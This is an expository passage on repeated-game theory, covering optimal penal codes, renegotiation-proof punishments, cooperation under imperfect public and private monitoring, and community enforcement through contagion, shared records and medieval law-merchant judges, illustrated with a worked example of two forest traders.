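The folk theorems concern players with δ close to 1. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, made it easier to find exactly which agreements can last at a given δ, such as 0.6. He showed that a group of n players needs only n + 1 paths of play, one to follow and one to punish each player. If Ada departs from the agreement, from Ben's punishment or from her own, everyone goes to the start of Ada's punishment. There is therefore no need to search through schemes with different punishments for small breaches, large breaches and repeat offences.

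With discounting, each player has a worst subgame perfect equilibrium. In any equilibrium with finely graded punishments, each punishment of Ada can be replaced by the worst equilibrium for her. Her payoff from keeping to the agreement is unchanged, and her payoff from breaching it is the same or lower, so she still keeps to it. The replacement is credible because it is an equilibrium. Abreu called the set of worst punishments an optimal penal code. A path of play can last if and only if, at every point, each player prefers continuing to taking the best immediate gain and then receiving their own worst punishment.

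If players see every action and make no mistakes, a punishment that deters cheating is never carried out, so its severity does no harm. Minor and serious cheating can therefore carry the same penalty.

The worst punishment can be hard to find, and it may treat the players differently. *Repeated Games* (Ray 2006) works through an example of Abreu's in which two firms each choose low, medium or high output. These are the row firm's payoffs.

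| | Other: low | Other: medium | Other: high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Low** | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| **Medium** | 15 | 7 | −4 |
| **High** | 7 | 5 | −15 |

The firms want to keep output low and earn 10 each. If they punish cheating by producing medium output for ever, which is the one-shot equilibrium, δ must be at least 5/8. If they instead both produce high output for one round and then return to low output, δ need only be at least 3/5. The difficulty is now getting the firms to carry out the punishment, because each earns −15 in that round.

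A punishment aimed at the offender does better still. In the first round, the offender produces medium output and the other player high output, so the offender gets −4 and the other player 5. From then on, the offender produces low output and the other player medium, for payoffs of 3 and 15. The offender's average payoff is −4(1−δ) + 3δ, which is at least the minmax payoff of 0 when δ ≥ 4/7. The offender accepts this punishment at a lower δ because −4 is a much smaller first-round loss than −15. The penalty comes instead from the offender's low payoffs in later rounds.

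Abreu had earlier studied the symmetric version, a harsh first round followed by cooperation, and called it a stick and carrot. According to *A note on Abreu (1986)* (yyasuda, 2005), it is the harshest punishment available whenever it brings the firms down to their minmax payoff. When it leaves them with more, some asymmetric punishment is harsher, but Abreu could describe those much less completely.

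Abreu's result also assumes that the players move simultaneously in each round. *When the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* (Mailath, Nocke and White, 2004) shows that the result can fail when they move in turn. In one example, a briber offers to split 10 between two officials, with x for the first and 10 − x for the second. The officials then decide whether to accept, and the three play this game twice. To make bribery pointless in the first round, both officials must refuse, so each needs a later reward at least as large as the bribe they turned down.

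A fixed reward could not prevent every first-round bribe, because each official would need a reward of 10 to refuse an offer of 10, and only 10 is available between them. Instead, the reward depends on the offer. If both officials refuse a split of 4 and 6, for example, the briber offers 4 and 6 again in the second round, and this time they accept. No bribe therefore succeeds in the first round.

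When players move in sequence within a round, some of the punishment has to happen in that same round. Punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, and the reward for doing it must match that loss. If Greif is right that exchange is normally sequential, this limits how far penal codes apply in practice.

### When both players would rather forgive

Subgame perfection rules out threats that one player would abandon alone, but allows threats that both would abandon together. Suppose Ada has cheated and grim trigger now gives both traders 1 a month for ever. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, point out that one of them could propose to overlook the offence and resume honest trade, which would benefit both. If they believed last month that cooperation could last, a single breach gives them no reason to stop believing it. But if Ada expects this conversation, the threat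 won't deter her from cheating, and cooperation cannot last.

The month of mutual harm has the same weakness, since both traders would rather skip it. The threat to call the forest warden in the last section has it too, since both would rather leave empty bags than carry it out. If they can talk, they will agree to do that, and without the threat the agreement fails in the final round and then in each earlier one.

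Farrell and Maskin, and independently Bernheim and Ray in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games* (1989), proposed a test for this. A subgame perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if no situation that can arise under it is better for both players than another. Grim trigger fails because cooperation gives each player 3 and punishment gives each player 1.

The remedy is to punish in a way that benefits the victim. Suppose a trader who cheats must do penance, leaving a full bag next month while the victim leaves an empty one. After that they go back to honest trade, and if the offender refuses, the penance is still due the following month. The conditions are:

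- **Cheating.** A cheat gains 2 now and loses 3 next month (0 instead of 3), so honest trade holds if 3δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/3.
- **Penance.** An offender who refuses gets 1 instead of 0 this month, and next month gets 0 instead of 3. Accepting is better if δ ≥ 1/3.
- **Punishing.** The victim gets 5 instead of 3 and has no wish to cancel.

The agreement therefore works if δ is at least 2/3. This threshold is higher than grim trigger's because the penance lasts only one month. Two months of penance lower it to about 0.58. The traders can lower it further, to grim trigger's threshold of one half, if they toss a coin that both can see after each month of penance. They resume honest trade on heads and add another month of penance on tails.

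| Punishment | Lowest δ | Victim's payoff in the first month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defect for ever | 0.50 | 1 |
| Both play H for a month | 0.40 | −2 |
| One month of penance | 0.67 | 5 |
| Penance until the coin shows heads | 0.50 | 5 |

Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, proved that with sufficiently patient players, renegotiation-proofness removes none of the feasible and individually rational outcomes of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because the punisher can always profit from punishing. Farrell and Maskin (1989), replying to him in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, acknowledge that early notes by one of them had claimed that renegotiation-proofness rules out cooperation. They agree that cooperation is renegotiation-proof at exactly the discount factors at which it is subgame perfect.

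The prisoner's dilemma is unusually kind in this respect. A trader who leaves an empty bag holds the offender down and earns the highest payoff in the game at the same time. Farrell and Maskin's general condition shows what other games need. For each player there must be a pair of actions at which that player's best reply earns less than the agreement gives them, while the other player earns at least as much as under the agreement. (Their proof contained an error. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”*, repaired it with slightly stronger conditions.)

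Farrell and Maskin apply the condition to two firms that share a monopoly profit. When the firms compete in quantities, each must receive more than a ninth of the profit. If one firm's share were smaller, the other could punish it only by producing so much that both lost money. When they compete in prices, each needs nearly a third. In a version of stone, paper, scissors where both players lose on a tie, only the one-shot equilibrium meets the condition. It gives each player an average of 1/3, although taking turns to win would give each 1/2.

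Renegotiation also matters in the forest trade once H is available. At a δ of 0.4, cheating is unattractive only if the cheat's future is worth 0, and the victim can ensure this only by starting with H. The victim then gets at most 1 in the first month. Even with 5 in every later month, the victim would average 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6, less than the 3 from forgiving. The cheat also prefers forgiveness, so no renegotiation-proof agreement can keep trade honest at that δ. The ability to hurt each other helped Ada and Ben only because they could commit not to forgive each other too soon.

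### Is renegotiation-proofness the right demand?

The best argument for requiring punishments to survive renegotiation is consistency. Economists usually assume that players find their way to a good equilibrium, and the natural explanation is that they talk beforehand. Farrell and Maskin argue that if talking can get players into a good equilibrium, talking again should get them out of a bad one.

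It is less clear what the players should compare. Weak renegotiation-proofness involves comparing only outcomes within a single plan, so permanent mutual defection passes because it never leads to anything better. Farrell and Maskin's stronger version also rules out a plan if another weakly renegotiation-proof plan is better for both players at any point. This version can rule out every equilibrium, as it does in price competition between two very patient firms.

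Ray (2006), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, finds problems even with the weak version, which he helped to introduce. A theory that players will settle for a certain set of outcomes can undermine itself. Players who believed it might have enough rewards and threats to support something better for both today, and they would then abandon the set.

Insisting on the best available outcome at every point can even make cooperation break down periodically. In another of Ray's examples, a lender threatens to allow a borrower who defaults only a less profitable project. The threat survives renegotiation because the lender doesn't care which project the borrower runs. The more rounds remain, the larger the loans this threat can support, until they are too large for the less profitable project. The threat then no longer works, so in a game one round longer, the opening loan falls back to its original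 size and the build-up starts again.

Farrell and Maskin describe several proposals from theorists who doubt that players would cancel punishments so readily. David Pearce assumes that players drop a punishment only if some other scheme would leave both better off even at its worst moment. The loss from renegotiation then vanishes as δ approaches 1. Geir Asheim assumes a social norm that either player can invoke again at any time. If Ben agrees to cancel Ada's punishment, he can cheat her and then call for a return to the norm, which prescribes no penalty for what he did in the meantime. Ada can foresee this, so she has reason to leave the punishment in place.

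Later work models the bargaining itself. In *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, players can keep punishments from being cancelled by penalising whoever proposes to cancel them and rewarding whoever refuses. Miller and Watson model what happens when the parties fail to agree, and find that the benefits the parties can achieve depend heavily on their relative bargaining power.

The demand seems reasonable for two partners who can talk privately and who both lose by punishing. They will probably forgive each other, so they need an agreement that compensates the victim. The case for it is weaker in larger groups. Farrell and Maskin doubt that their definitions suit more than two players, since some members could renegotiate without the rest. Many people are also willing to punish at a loss to themselves, so some threats that the theory would rule out are credible.

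Compensation can give its recipient a reason to lie about a breach, while a punishment that harms both players does not. If only Ben can see what Ada left for him, he can claim that a full bag was empty and collect 5 next month instead of 3.

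## Theory: cooperation when actions are seen imperfectly

So far Ada and Ben have each known exactly what the other left in the forest, which game theorists call perfect monitoring. Under public monitoring, all players see the same noisy signal of what everyone did. Under private monitoring, each player gets a separate signal and does not know what the others saw. Wolitzky's MIT lecture slides, *Lectures 5—6* (2024), illustrate the difference with competing firms. Monitoring is public if each firm secretly chooses how much to produce and all of them then see the market price. It is private if each firm secretly sets its own price and sees only its own sales. In both cases, a bad month may mean that a rival cheated or that demand fell.

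### Punishing bad luck

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a cartel with public monitoring. The price depends on total output and on random demand, so a firm that sees a low price can't tell whether a rival overproduced. The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the price falls below it, they all switch to their one-shot equilibrium output for a fixed number of periods, and then restrict output again.

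No firm breaks this agreement, because each does best by restricting output. When the price collapses, every firm can therefore work out that weak demand was to blame. They start the price war anyway, because a firm that expected its rivals to overlook low prices would overproduce. On this account, which economists have tested on real cartels, price wars are a regular cost of collusion and need not mean that anyone cheated.

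The threat is credible for the same reason Friedman's is, but it fails the renegotiation test from the last section. The firms have even more reason to cancel the punishment here, because they all know that nobody cheated.

### What a false alarm costs

Suppose Ada and Ben send sealed bags to a shop in town that handles both their supplies. Each month the shopkeeper tells them both whether the stock came up short. If both bags were full, she reports a shortage with probability 0.1, because rats get into the store. If one bag was empty, the probability is 0.6, but she doesn't know whose bag it was. The payoffs in the table are now averages over good and bad luck, since a trader who saw an exact payoff every month could work out what the other had done.

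The traders agree to leave full bags. After a shortage report they toss a weighted coin that both can see, and with probability φ they defect for ever. Write p for the probability of a shortage report after mutual cooperation, q for its probability after one defection, and v for a trader's average payoff. A report then costs each trader, in units of one month's payoff,

L = φ × (v − P) × δ/(1−δ).

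A cheat gains T − R now and raises the chance of losing L by q − p. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if L is at least (T−R)/(q−p), which is 2/0.5 = 4. Honest traders still face this loss with probability p every month, so v = R − pL. The best agreement sets L as low as it can, at 4, which gives

v = R − (T−R) × p/(q−p) = 3 − 0.4 = 2.6.

The discount factor has dropped out because more patient traders give more weight to the future losses from a breakdown, so breakdowns can be rarer, and the two effects cancel exactly. The right φ is about 0.63 when δ is 0.8 and about 0.13 when δ is 0.95. Patience matters only for whether the agreement can work at all. Even if every shortage report ends the trade (φ = 1), L reaches 4 only when 1.6δ/(1−δ) ≥ 4, or δ ≥ 5/7.

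Patient traders lose the most from being unforgiving. At a δ of 0.99, traders who defect for ever after the first shortage report average only 1.18, barely more than if they had never cooperated, because the first false alarm comes after ten months on average. With the right φ, about 0.025, honest trade lasts 33 years on average. A fixed spell of punishment, as in Green and Porter's cartel, does nearly as well as the coin. At a δ of 0.9, three months of mutual defection after each shortage report are not quite enough to deter cheating, but four months are, and the traders then average 2.53.

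With the forest payoffs, the general condition works out as δ ≥ 1/(1 + q − 2p).

| Shortage report after mutual cooperation (p) | After one defection (q) | Best average payoff | Lowest δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 5/7 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.67 | 2/3 |
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 2.82 | 2/3 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 2 | 10/11 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 (no cooperation) | none |

Removing five false alarms in every hundred months lowers the patience traders need as much as catching ten more cheats in every hundred, and it raises the payoff more. So someone with money to spend on the shop should probably deal with the rats first. If cheating no more than doubles the chance of a bad report, joint punishment can't support any cooperation in this game, however patient the traders are.

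### Plans as promises

Wolitzky shows that 2.6 is the best the traders can do if both always act alike. An unequal plan might do better, but there are far too many plans to check one by one. Levin (2006), in *Repeated Games II*, credits Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti (1990) with much of the machinery for this problem. Their method replaces plans with promises of future payoffs:

1. Choose a set of payoff pairs that might be achievable.
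2. For each pair in the set, look for a choice of actions this month and, for each possible report, a promised pair of future payoffs that also belongs to the set.
3. Check that this month's payoffs and the promises average out to the original pair, with weights 1−δ and δ.
4. Check that neither trader would gain by acting differently this month, given the promises.

If every pair in the set passes, every pair is an equilibrium payoff. Each promise also belongs to the set, so the traders can split it into actions for next month and further promises. Repeating this gives them a complete plan, and by the one-shot test from the last section, nobody wants to depart from it.

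When δ = 0.9, the traders can produce any equal payoff from 1 to 2.6 each using promises from the same range. To produce 1, both leave empty bags and promise 1 whatever the report. To produce 2.6, both leave full bags and promise 2.6 after a good report and about 2.16 after a shortage. An honest trader then gets 0.1 × 3 this month plus an expected promise worth 2.3 after discounting, for a total of 2.6. A cheat gets 0.1 × 5 plus an expected promise worth 2.1, for the same total. The traders can produce any payoff in between by randomizing between the two plans.

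The procedure for finding equilibrium payoffs starts with all feasible pairs, removes those that fail the checks, and repeats with the smaller set. The pairs that are never removed are exactly the payoffs of the equilibria in which players respond only to public signals. This restriction matters because players who also respond to their own secret actions may have different beliefs about how play will continue.

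Unequal plans don't solve the problem for the forest traders. If a shortage report moved future payoffs from Ada to Ben, it would deter Ada from cheating but give Ben an extra reason to cheat, because he would profit from the shortage. A report that is equally strong evidence of cheating by either trader can deter both only by making both worse off.

Randomising between cooperating and defecting can help a little. In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) give an example of a prisoner's dilemma with two signals, where the bad signal becomes very likely only when both players defect. A player who occasionally defects therefore makes the other's defections easier to detect. This raises the best equal payoff from 1 to about 1.04, but it requires the players to know the discount factor precisely.

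### Signals that point to one person

Now suppose the shopkeeper opens the bags before mixing their contents, and announces a mark against each trader whose bag seems short. The rats do as much damage as before. A trader who left a full bag gets a mark with probability 0.1, and one who left an empty bag gets a mark with probability 0.6.

Wolitzky's solution for this case lets the players pay each other. With the forest payoffs, a marked trader pays the other 4. Cheating gains 2 but raises the expected fine by 0.5 × 4 = 2, so a trader gains nothing by it, and a slightly larger fine would make cheating a loss. Honest traders each pay and receive an average of 0.4 a month, so their average payoff is still the full 3. If someone refuses to pay, both defect forever. Refusing saves 4 now and costs 2 a month from then on, so a trader pays if δ is at least 2/3. The payoff is higher and the threshold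 lower than under the joint report, and the only change is that the traders know whose bag seemed short.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved that sufficiently patient players can do this without money. Their central condition is that, for any two players, a deviation by one never produces the same distribution of public outcomes as a deviation by the other. The players can then respond to a bad outcome by shifting future payoffs from the player suspected of deviating to the other, which makes every feasible payoff above the minmax level achievable again. When each player has two actions, the condition requires at least three possible signals, so a signal that is only "short" or "not short" is not enough.

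The transfer might be penance, as in the last section. A month of penance yields 5 in total, compared with 6 for honest trade, so it wastes 1. But when δ is close to 1, a very small shift in future payoffs is enough to deter cheating. Roughly, the traders can keep an account in which marks against Ada offset marks against Ben, and settle it only when it gets far out of balance. The waste shrinks towards zero as δ approaches 1.

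The theorem requires only that the signals distinguish between the players, however faintly. This is a weakness at ordinary values of δ. If cheating raised the chance of a mark only from 0.10 to 0.11, the fine would have to be 200, and no trader with a δ below 0.99 would pay it. The fines also give each trader a reason to want marks against the other, so the scheme depends on the shopkeeper's honesty.

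### Trading patience against information

Splitting a monthly exchange into smaller weekly ones, as the first section advises, helps cooperation under perfect monitoring. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) shows that it can hurt cooperation when monitoring is imperfect. A lower interest rate, meaning more patience, always improves the prospects for cooperation. But when the interest rate is already low, shortening the rounds or speeding up the reports makes cooperation harder to sustain.

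Less frequent reports can help. Suppose the original shopkeeper, who can't tell the bags apart, reports only every second month, giving both months' results at once, and the traders risk a breakdown only if both months were short. Honest traders have two short months with probability 0.01, and a single defection in either month raises this to 0.06. The same threat now deters cheating in both months, so the expected loss from breakdowns is spread over two months, and the best average payoff rises from 2.6 to about 2.8. The first month's result must be held back, because a trader who knew it was good could cheat in the second month without risk. However, the punishment must be much harsher, and the scheme works only if δ is about 0.96 or more.

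When rounds are very short, whether cooperation survives depends on the kind of signal the players see. Wolitzky considers players who punish each other jointly and see signals that arrive at random moments. Some cooperation can survive if the signals are accidents that cheating makes more frequent, but none does if they are successes that effort makes more frequent. In the second case, the players can only punish rounds without a success, which are almost no evidence of shirking because most short rounds pass without one even when everyone works hard. Joint punishment also fails if the signal is a running total blurred by normally distributed noise, such as a price that fluctuates every second. So firms that can adjust their output very often may find collusion harder, although they learn of a price change sooner.

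Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, give a general limit on how far patience can make up for poor information. In any equilibrium, on average over the whole game,

gain from deviating ≤ √( δ/(1−δ) × detectability × payoff variance ).

Payoff variance is how much a player's payoff varies during play. It matters because rewards and punishments must make payoffs vary. Detectability measures how much the probabilities of the signals change when someone deviates. For a signal with two values it is (q−p)²/(p(1−p)), which gives 2.78 for the shopkeeper's joint report. It would be 0.11 if cheating raised the chance of a shortage report only to 0.2.

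When detectability is small relative to 1−δ, every equilibrium is close to one-shot play. When detectability is large relative to 1−δ, and the signals are public and provide enough information about each player separately, a folk theorem holds. Detectability depends on the square of the gap q − p, so if the gap halves, players who can't pay each other need a relationship roughly four times as long to sustain cooperation.

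The square root is surprising because the future as a whole has a weight of δ/(1−δ) relative to the present. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 8*, explains it with players who collect signals for a long time before deciding whether to punish. Discounting limits the useful length of this period to about 1/(1−δ) rounds. Over that many rounds, chance alone shifts the number of bad signals by about the square root of the number of rounds, so a single deviation rarely changes the decision.

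The limit also applies if a neutral mediator gathers all the signals and privately tells each player what to do. Changing who sees what therefore can't sustain cooperation in a group that has too little information in total. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion about signals that satisfy differential privacy, a computer-science standard under which one person's action barely changes the distribution of what others see. A large group with such signals can sustain only approximate equilibria of the one-shot game, because the signals reveal too little about any one player's cheating to support punishment.

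### When nobody knows what the others saw

Players learn from a public signal when to punish as well as whom to suspect. Now suppose there is no shopkeeper, and each trader forms a private impression of the other's bag. As before, a full bag seems empty with probability 0.1, and an empty bag seems empty with probability 0.6. The traders' errors are independent of each other.

Suppose Ada's bag seems empty to Ben. If they have an agreement that both keep, he knows that she left a full bag and that he misperceived it. She doesn't know what he saw and expects to go on trading honestly. Punishing her may cause their cooperation to break down for no reason, so he would rather ignore what he saw. But if he always ignores bags that seem empty, Ada can cheat without being punished.

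Wolitzky proves this for a two-period game, a prisoner's dilemma followed by a chance to coordinate on a good or a bad outcome. If the players' private signals are independent, both players defect in the first period of every equilibrium in which each strictly prefers their own strategy. They defect even if the signals are 99.9% accurate, although they could cooperate if the signals were perfect. Players can still cooperate if their private signals are accurate and closely correlated, because a player who gets a bad signal can be fairly sure that the other got one too.

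One way out is for players to randomise, so that a bad signal really is evidence about what the other did. Each player then has to track what the other probably believes, which makes such equilibria hard to construct. The belief-free approach avoids this by making each player's payoff independent of their own choice. At a δ of 0.9, Ben might follow these rules:

- While he is content, he leaves full bags. If Ada's bag seems empty, he becomes aggrieved with probability 0.56.
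- While he is aggrieved, he leaves empty bags. If Ada's bag seems full, he becomes content again with probability 0.28.

With these probabilities, Ada's expected payoff is 2.6 if Ben is content and 1.8 if he is aggrieved, whether she leaves a full bag or an empty one. She therefore doesn't need to know what he saw. If she follows the same rules, the same is true for Ben. If both start out content, they average 2.6 each, as they did with the public report, but the threshold rises to 5/6.

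This is ingenious but hard to believe as a description of people. Ben responds to an impression that gives him no reason to change his behaviour, with exactly the probability that keeps Ada indifferent. Wolitzky points out that if players had slight, changing preferences, these would presumably decide what an indifferent player does. The probabilities also depend on δ. When δ is 0.95, Ben should become aggrieved with probability 0.26 instead of 0.56. Cavounidis and colleagues find that in the prisoner's dilemma with independent private signals, permanent defection is the only strategy that remains in equilibrium at every sufficiently high discount factor.

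In principle, though, the folk theorem still holds under private monitoring. Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proved it for almost all two-player games in which each player's signal can take enough different values, even if the players can't talk or see a shared coin toss. In his proof, players judge each other over long review phases and use their actions as a code to coordinate punishments. Coordination is easier when players can talk. Sugaya (2012), in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, showed that if players can make costless public statements, it is enough that each player's actions have statistically distinguishable effects on the signals. The theorem then covers payoffs above those of a one-shot equilibrium. For people designing an agreement, a regular meeting where participants compare what they saw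 looks far more practical than a code.

### Testing before punishing

In practice, institutions often collect noisy evidence for some time and punish only when innocence is hard to believe. In *Test-then-Punish*, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) give the example of sports regulators, who track an athlete's blood values over years and impose sanctions when natural variation no longer plausibly explains them.

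The model concerns agreements to randomise. Suppose Ada may leave an empty bag in half of all months, and decides by tossing a coin at home. Ben sees each bag perfectly but never sees the coin, so he can't tell from one empty bag whether Ada cheated. If she follows the coin, though, the chance of ten empty bags in a row is only 1 in 1,024. Under test-then-punish, the players keep to the agreement while they test whether each other's record is consistent with it. If a test fails, they switch permanently to a one-shot equilibrium.

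Capitaine and colleagues offer two kinds of test. The first updates the evidence after every round and keeps the chance of ever punishing an innocent player below a chosen limit, however long the game lasts. It covers only players who deviate in the same way every round, so it gives no guarantee against someone who builds a good record and then exploits it. The second divides the game into blocks and tests each block separately. It deters any pattern of deviation, and the threats are credible after nearly every history likely to arise. But each new block brings another chance of a false alarm, and the test does not limit the total chance of one over the whole game.

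Players must be more patient when cheating takes longer to detect. If a test takes 20 rounds on average to catch a cheat, an agreement that would require a δ of 0.5 with immediate detection requires about 0.97. Capitaine and colleagues also settle for approximate equilibria, in which a player may still gain slightly from deviations too small for the test to detect. This seems to fit real audits, which tolerate small discrepancies. It is also part of the reason these strategies can make false punishment so rare, since an exact equilibrium would have to deter small deviations too.

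Testing gets harder as the group grows, because each additional player might be wrongly accused. To keep the chance of any false alarm among ten players below 5%, the method limits the false-alarm rate of each player's test to 0.5%, and a stricter test takes longer to catch a real cheat.

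## Theory: large groups, shared records and enforcers

Now suppose that a hundred traders use the forest and that a new lottery pairs them each month. If Ben cheats Ada, they won't meet again for more than eight years on average, so she can do little to punish him herself. Other traders must do it for her, which game theorists call community enforcement. They need some way of reacting to what Ben did and a reason to do so.

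### Contagion

A community can punish Ben even if nobody learns his name. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, studied communities in which traders know only what happened in their own exchanges. Everyone starts by leaving full bags. Anyone who leaves or receives an empty bag leaves empty bags from then on, whoever the partner is. If Ben cheats Ada, both leave empty bags next month, their new partners do the same the month after, and the number of defectors roughly doubles each month until nobody cooperates.

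With the forest payoffs, this threat deters Ben only if δ is at least 0.5 for two traders, about 0.69 for four, 0.74 for six and 0.93 for a thousand. The threshold rises slowly because defection spreads by doubling and so reaches a thousand traders in about a year.

It is less clear why Ada should join in. Pei (2023) explains in *Lecture 16* that a trader who has just met her first empty bag thinks hardly anyone else has, so she may prefer to leave full bags and slow the spread. The forest traders gain enough from defecting to spread it, but suppose there are six of them, δ is 0.9 and T is only 3.5. Next month Ada gains 0.5 by leaving an empty bag for an unsuspecting partner, but she also creates another defector, which reduces her gains from later trade by about 0.85. Even allowing for the chance that she meets Ben again, she does slightly better with a full bag. This happens only when δ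 is above about 0.83, so here patience makes the threat less credible.

Kandori avoided the problem by assuming that a trader who is cheated loses a great deal, so leaving a full bag while defection is spreading is dangerous. Pei points out that in a large community this loss may have to be implausibly high. Glenn Ellison found a better solution in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994). Each month a public lottery may declare an amnesty, after which everyone goes back to full bags. Ada then has less reason to slow the spread of defection, because an amnesty will probably end it soon. Amnesties also weaken the threat against Ben, so they must not come too often. In the six-trader example, any monthly chance of an amnesty between about 8% and 48% works.

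Ellison also showed that patient traders don't need the lottery if they run several separate games at once. In the example, bags in odd months could depend only on what happened in earlier odd months, and bags in even months only on earlier even months. The weight on the next round of each game is then 0.9², or 0.81, which is low enough for Ada to punish and high enough to deter Ben.

Under Kandori's rule, a single bag left empty by mistake eventually ends all cooperation. Ellison's version has amnesties that let the community recover from occasional, unrelated mistakes. Ellison conceded that it would still fail if even one "crazy" player always defected, and that it is "fairly implausible" to assume a large population has no such players. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that anonymous players in a large group cannot cooperate at all, whatever their strategies and however patient they are, if some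 of them may always defect and the number who do is uncertain in a smooth way. Roughly, if nobody knows whether there are 40 habitual defectors or 41, Ben can behave like one more of them with hardly any effect.

### What a shared record must show

Under contagion, innocent traders punish each other because they can't tell who cheated first. Suppose instead that the shopkeeper keeps a book of each trader's standing, which everyone can read for free before leaving a bag. Traders in good standing leave full bags for each other. Anyone who leaves an empty bag for a trader in good standing falls into bad standing and gets only empty bags from then on. A cheat therefore faces the same payoffs as under grim trigger, so the threshold for δ is again one half, however large the community is and even if no two traders meet twice.

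*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) proves a similar result for a milder rule, under which a cheat does penance by leaving a full bag for the next trader he meets and getting an empty one. With the forest payoffs, this rule needs a δ of 2/3, as does a month of penance between two fixed partners.

The book has to show whether an empty bag was cheating or justified punishment. Suppose it lists only whether each trader's past bags were full or empty. When Ada meets a known cheat, she is supposed to leave an empty bag, but this earns her the same mark as cheating an honest trader. To deter cheating, a mark must reduce its owner's payoff by at least 2. Ada loses only 1 by leaving the cheat a full bag, so she would rather do that than take the mark, and the cheat goes unpunished.

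Such a simple record can work if being cheated hurts more. If S were −2 instead of 0, Ada would lose 3 by leaving a full bag for a cheat. A mark that reduced her later payoffs by between 2 and 3 would then deter her from cheating an honest trader, which gains her 2, but not from punishing a cheat, which saves her 3. Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, report that in their earlier work with Clark, on players who see only their partners' past actions, how efficient cooperation can be depends on how the loss from being cheated compares with the gain from cheating. In the forest trade the loss is 1 and the gain is 2, so such a record does not work.

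Standing avoids the difficulty because it accounts for whom a trader defected on. Kandori proved a folk theorem for communities in which everyone carries a label that changes by a fixed rule. The label can be simple, but someone has to look further back than the last exchange to keep it correct. Milgrom and colleagues cite Kandori's further result that players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma need at least two rounds of each partner's history.

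Accidents do more damage in a community than between two fixed partners. In Fudenberg and Wolitzky's model, an exchange succeeds with probability p if both partners cooperate and never succeeds otherwise. Players see each other's past successes and failures, but not who caused a failure. After a failure, a player may fall into bad standing, with a probability just high enough to deter cheating. A player in good standing who meets one in bad standing also suffers a failure, and may then fall into bad standing too. The table applies their formulas to the forest trade, assuming patient players and a 5% chance that an honest exchange fails.

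| Temptation (T) | Same partner throughout | New partner each month | New partner, with the right to refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2.89 | 1 (no cooperation) | 2.80 |
| 4 | 2.95 | 2.77 | 2.90 |
| 3.5 | 2.97 | 2.93 | 2.95 |

At T = 5, even the smallest chance of an accident destroys cooperation among strangers. In the last column, traders can refuse to deal with someone. Refusing gives the same payoff as mutual defection, and the record shows it as a refusal rather than a failure. Bad standing then stops spreading to innocent people, and most of the gains from trade return.

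Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that communities are best at supporting low-stakes dealings. They assume that the temptation to defect grows faster than the benefits of cooperation as the stakes rise. This assumption is standard in the literature, but they know of no direct evidence for it. The result also depends on partners never settling for the worse of two available outcomes. Without this requirement, strangers can sometimes do as well as fixed partners.

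### The law merchant

Members of a close-knit group such as the Maghribi traders can keep track of each other's reputations by talking. At a fair that draws merchants from all over Europe, someone has to keep the record, and merchants must be willing to consult it and add to it. Milgrom and colleagues modeled this problem using the law merchant, the commercial law of medieval Europe, and the judges who applied it. In the model, no two traders meet twice, and none knows anything about a partner's past without asking the judge.

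In one of their examples, rescaled to the forest payoffs, consulting the judge costs 1, complaining costs 1, and half of any payment is lost in the transfer. Each month has five steps.

1. **Query.** Each trader pays the judge 1 to learn whether the partner has an unpaid judgment. Traders who don't ask lose the right to complain, so their partners would cheat them. Asking leads to honest trade, worth 2 after the fee, while not asking leads to a payoff of 1.
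2. **Trade.** If both have asked and neither has an unpaid judgment, both leave full bags. Otherwise both leave empty ones.
3. **Complaint.** A victim pays 1 to complain, and does so only if the award will cover it.
4. **Judgment.** The judge establishes what happened and makes an award that costs the cheat 2, of which 1 reaches the victim. This cancels the gain from cheating.
5. **Payment.** Nobody can force the cheat to pay. If he refuses, the judge records it and he earns 1 a month from then on instead of 2. He therefore pays if δ is at least 2/3.

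The award has to be large enough to deter cheating and make complaints worthwhile, but small enough that the cheat would rather pay than leave the market. Paying it must cost the cheat exactly 2 when δ is 2/3, but can cost anything from 2 to 9 when δ is 0.9.

Honest traders pay the fee every month, but nobody has to complain or pay damages. The record can be very short because it only has to list unpaid judgments. Truth on the Market's *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* (2025) argues that the model's key result is that merchants need adequate information about each other, which is much cheaper than complete information.

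The fee also gives traders a reason to check their partners' records. Each check helps to deter cheating against everyone else, and a trader could easily leave checking to others. However, the judge hears complaints only from people who have checked.

So far the judge has been honest by assumption. Milgrom and colleagues then let him demand a bribe from an honest trader by threatening to report a judgment that does not exist. In their equilibrium, a trader who pays once expects the judge to extort everything he can from then on. He therefore gains from only one more month of trade, in which he might as well cheat, whereas a trader who refuses loses a month of trade but can still profit from trade after that. In the example, traders refuse even the smallest bribe if δ is at least 3/4, so a judge who asks for one gains nothing and loses his fee.

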